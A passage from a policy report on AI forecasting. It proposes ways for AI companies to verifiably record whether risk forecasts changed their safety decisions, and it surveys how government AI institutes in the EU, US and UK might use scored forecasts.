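- what it planned to do before it saw the forecast
- the forecast itself, with its date
- what probability would have changed the plan
- what it then did
- who made the decision and can confirm this account

The company could write this down at the time and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the text. Once the details were no longer sensitive, it could release the document, and anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been altered. In the meantime, an independent reviewer with access to the records could report how many decisions the institute had advised on and how many plans had changed. Even two or three confirmed changes would be better evidence than a general assurance, as long as the reviewer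 also counted the cases where nothing changed.

It is harder to show that the change was an improvement. Reviewers could judge the original and revised plans without knowing which was which, based on what the company knew at the time. But experts in AI safety often disagree about the quality of research proposals, and they might disagree about safeguards too. The company should therefore also record what each plan is supposed to achieve, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get round a safeguard, and test whether the one it adopted does so.

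### Government AI institutes

There seems to be no public account of a government AI institute using scored forecasts to make a decision in 2025 or 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has given presentations to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to Britain's science and technology department, but that does not show how officials used what they heard.

The EU's AI Office began with little capacity for this work. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the most advanced AI and working out what it meant for the office. They asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on such systems, but they did not ask for anyone to score its predictions. The companies that signed the Code discussed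 its safety chapter at a taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such a group could agree on a common format for the timeline estimates so that the office could compare them.

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models independently of their developers, which forecasters of AI risk badly need. Before testing each new model, it could ask the developer, its own staff and a few outside forecasters for the probability that the model will succeed in the tests. The institute, which has no product to sell, would have the answer within weeks. After several rounds, it would know whose warnings had come early enough for a company to build safeguards.
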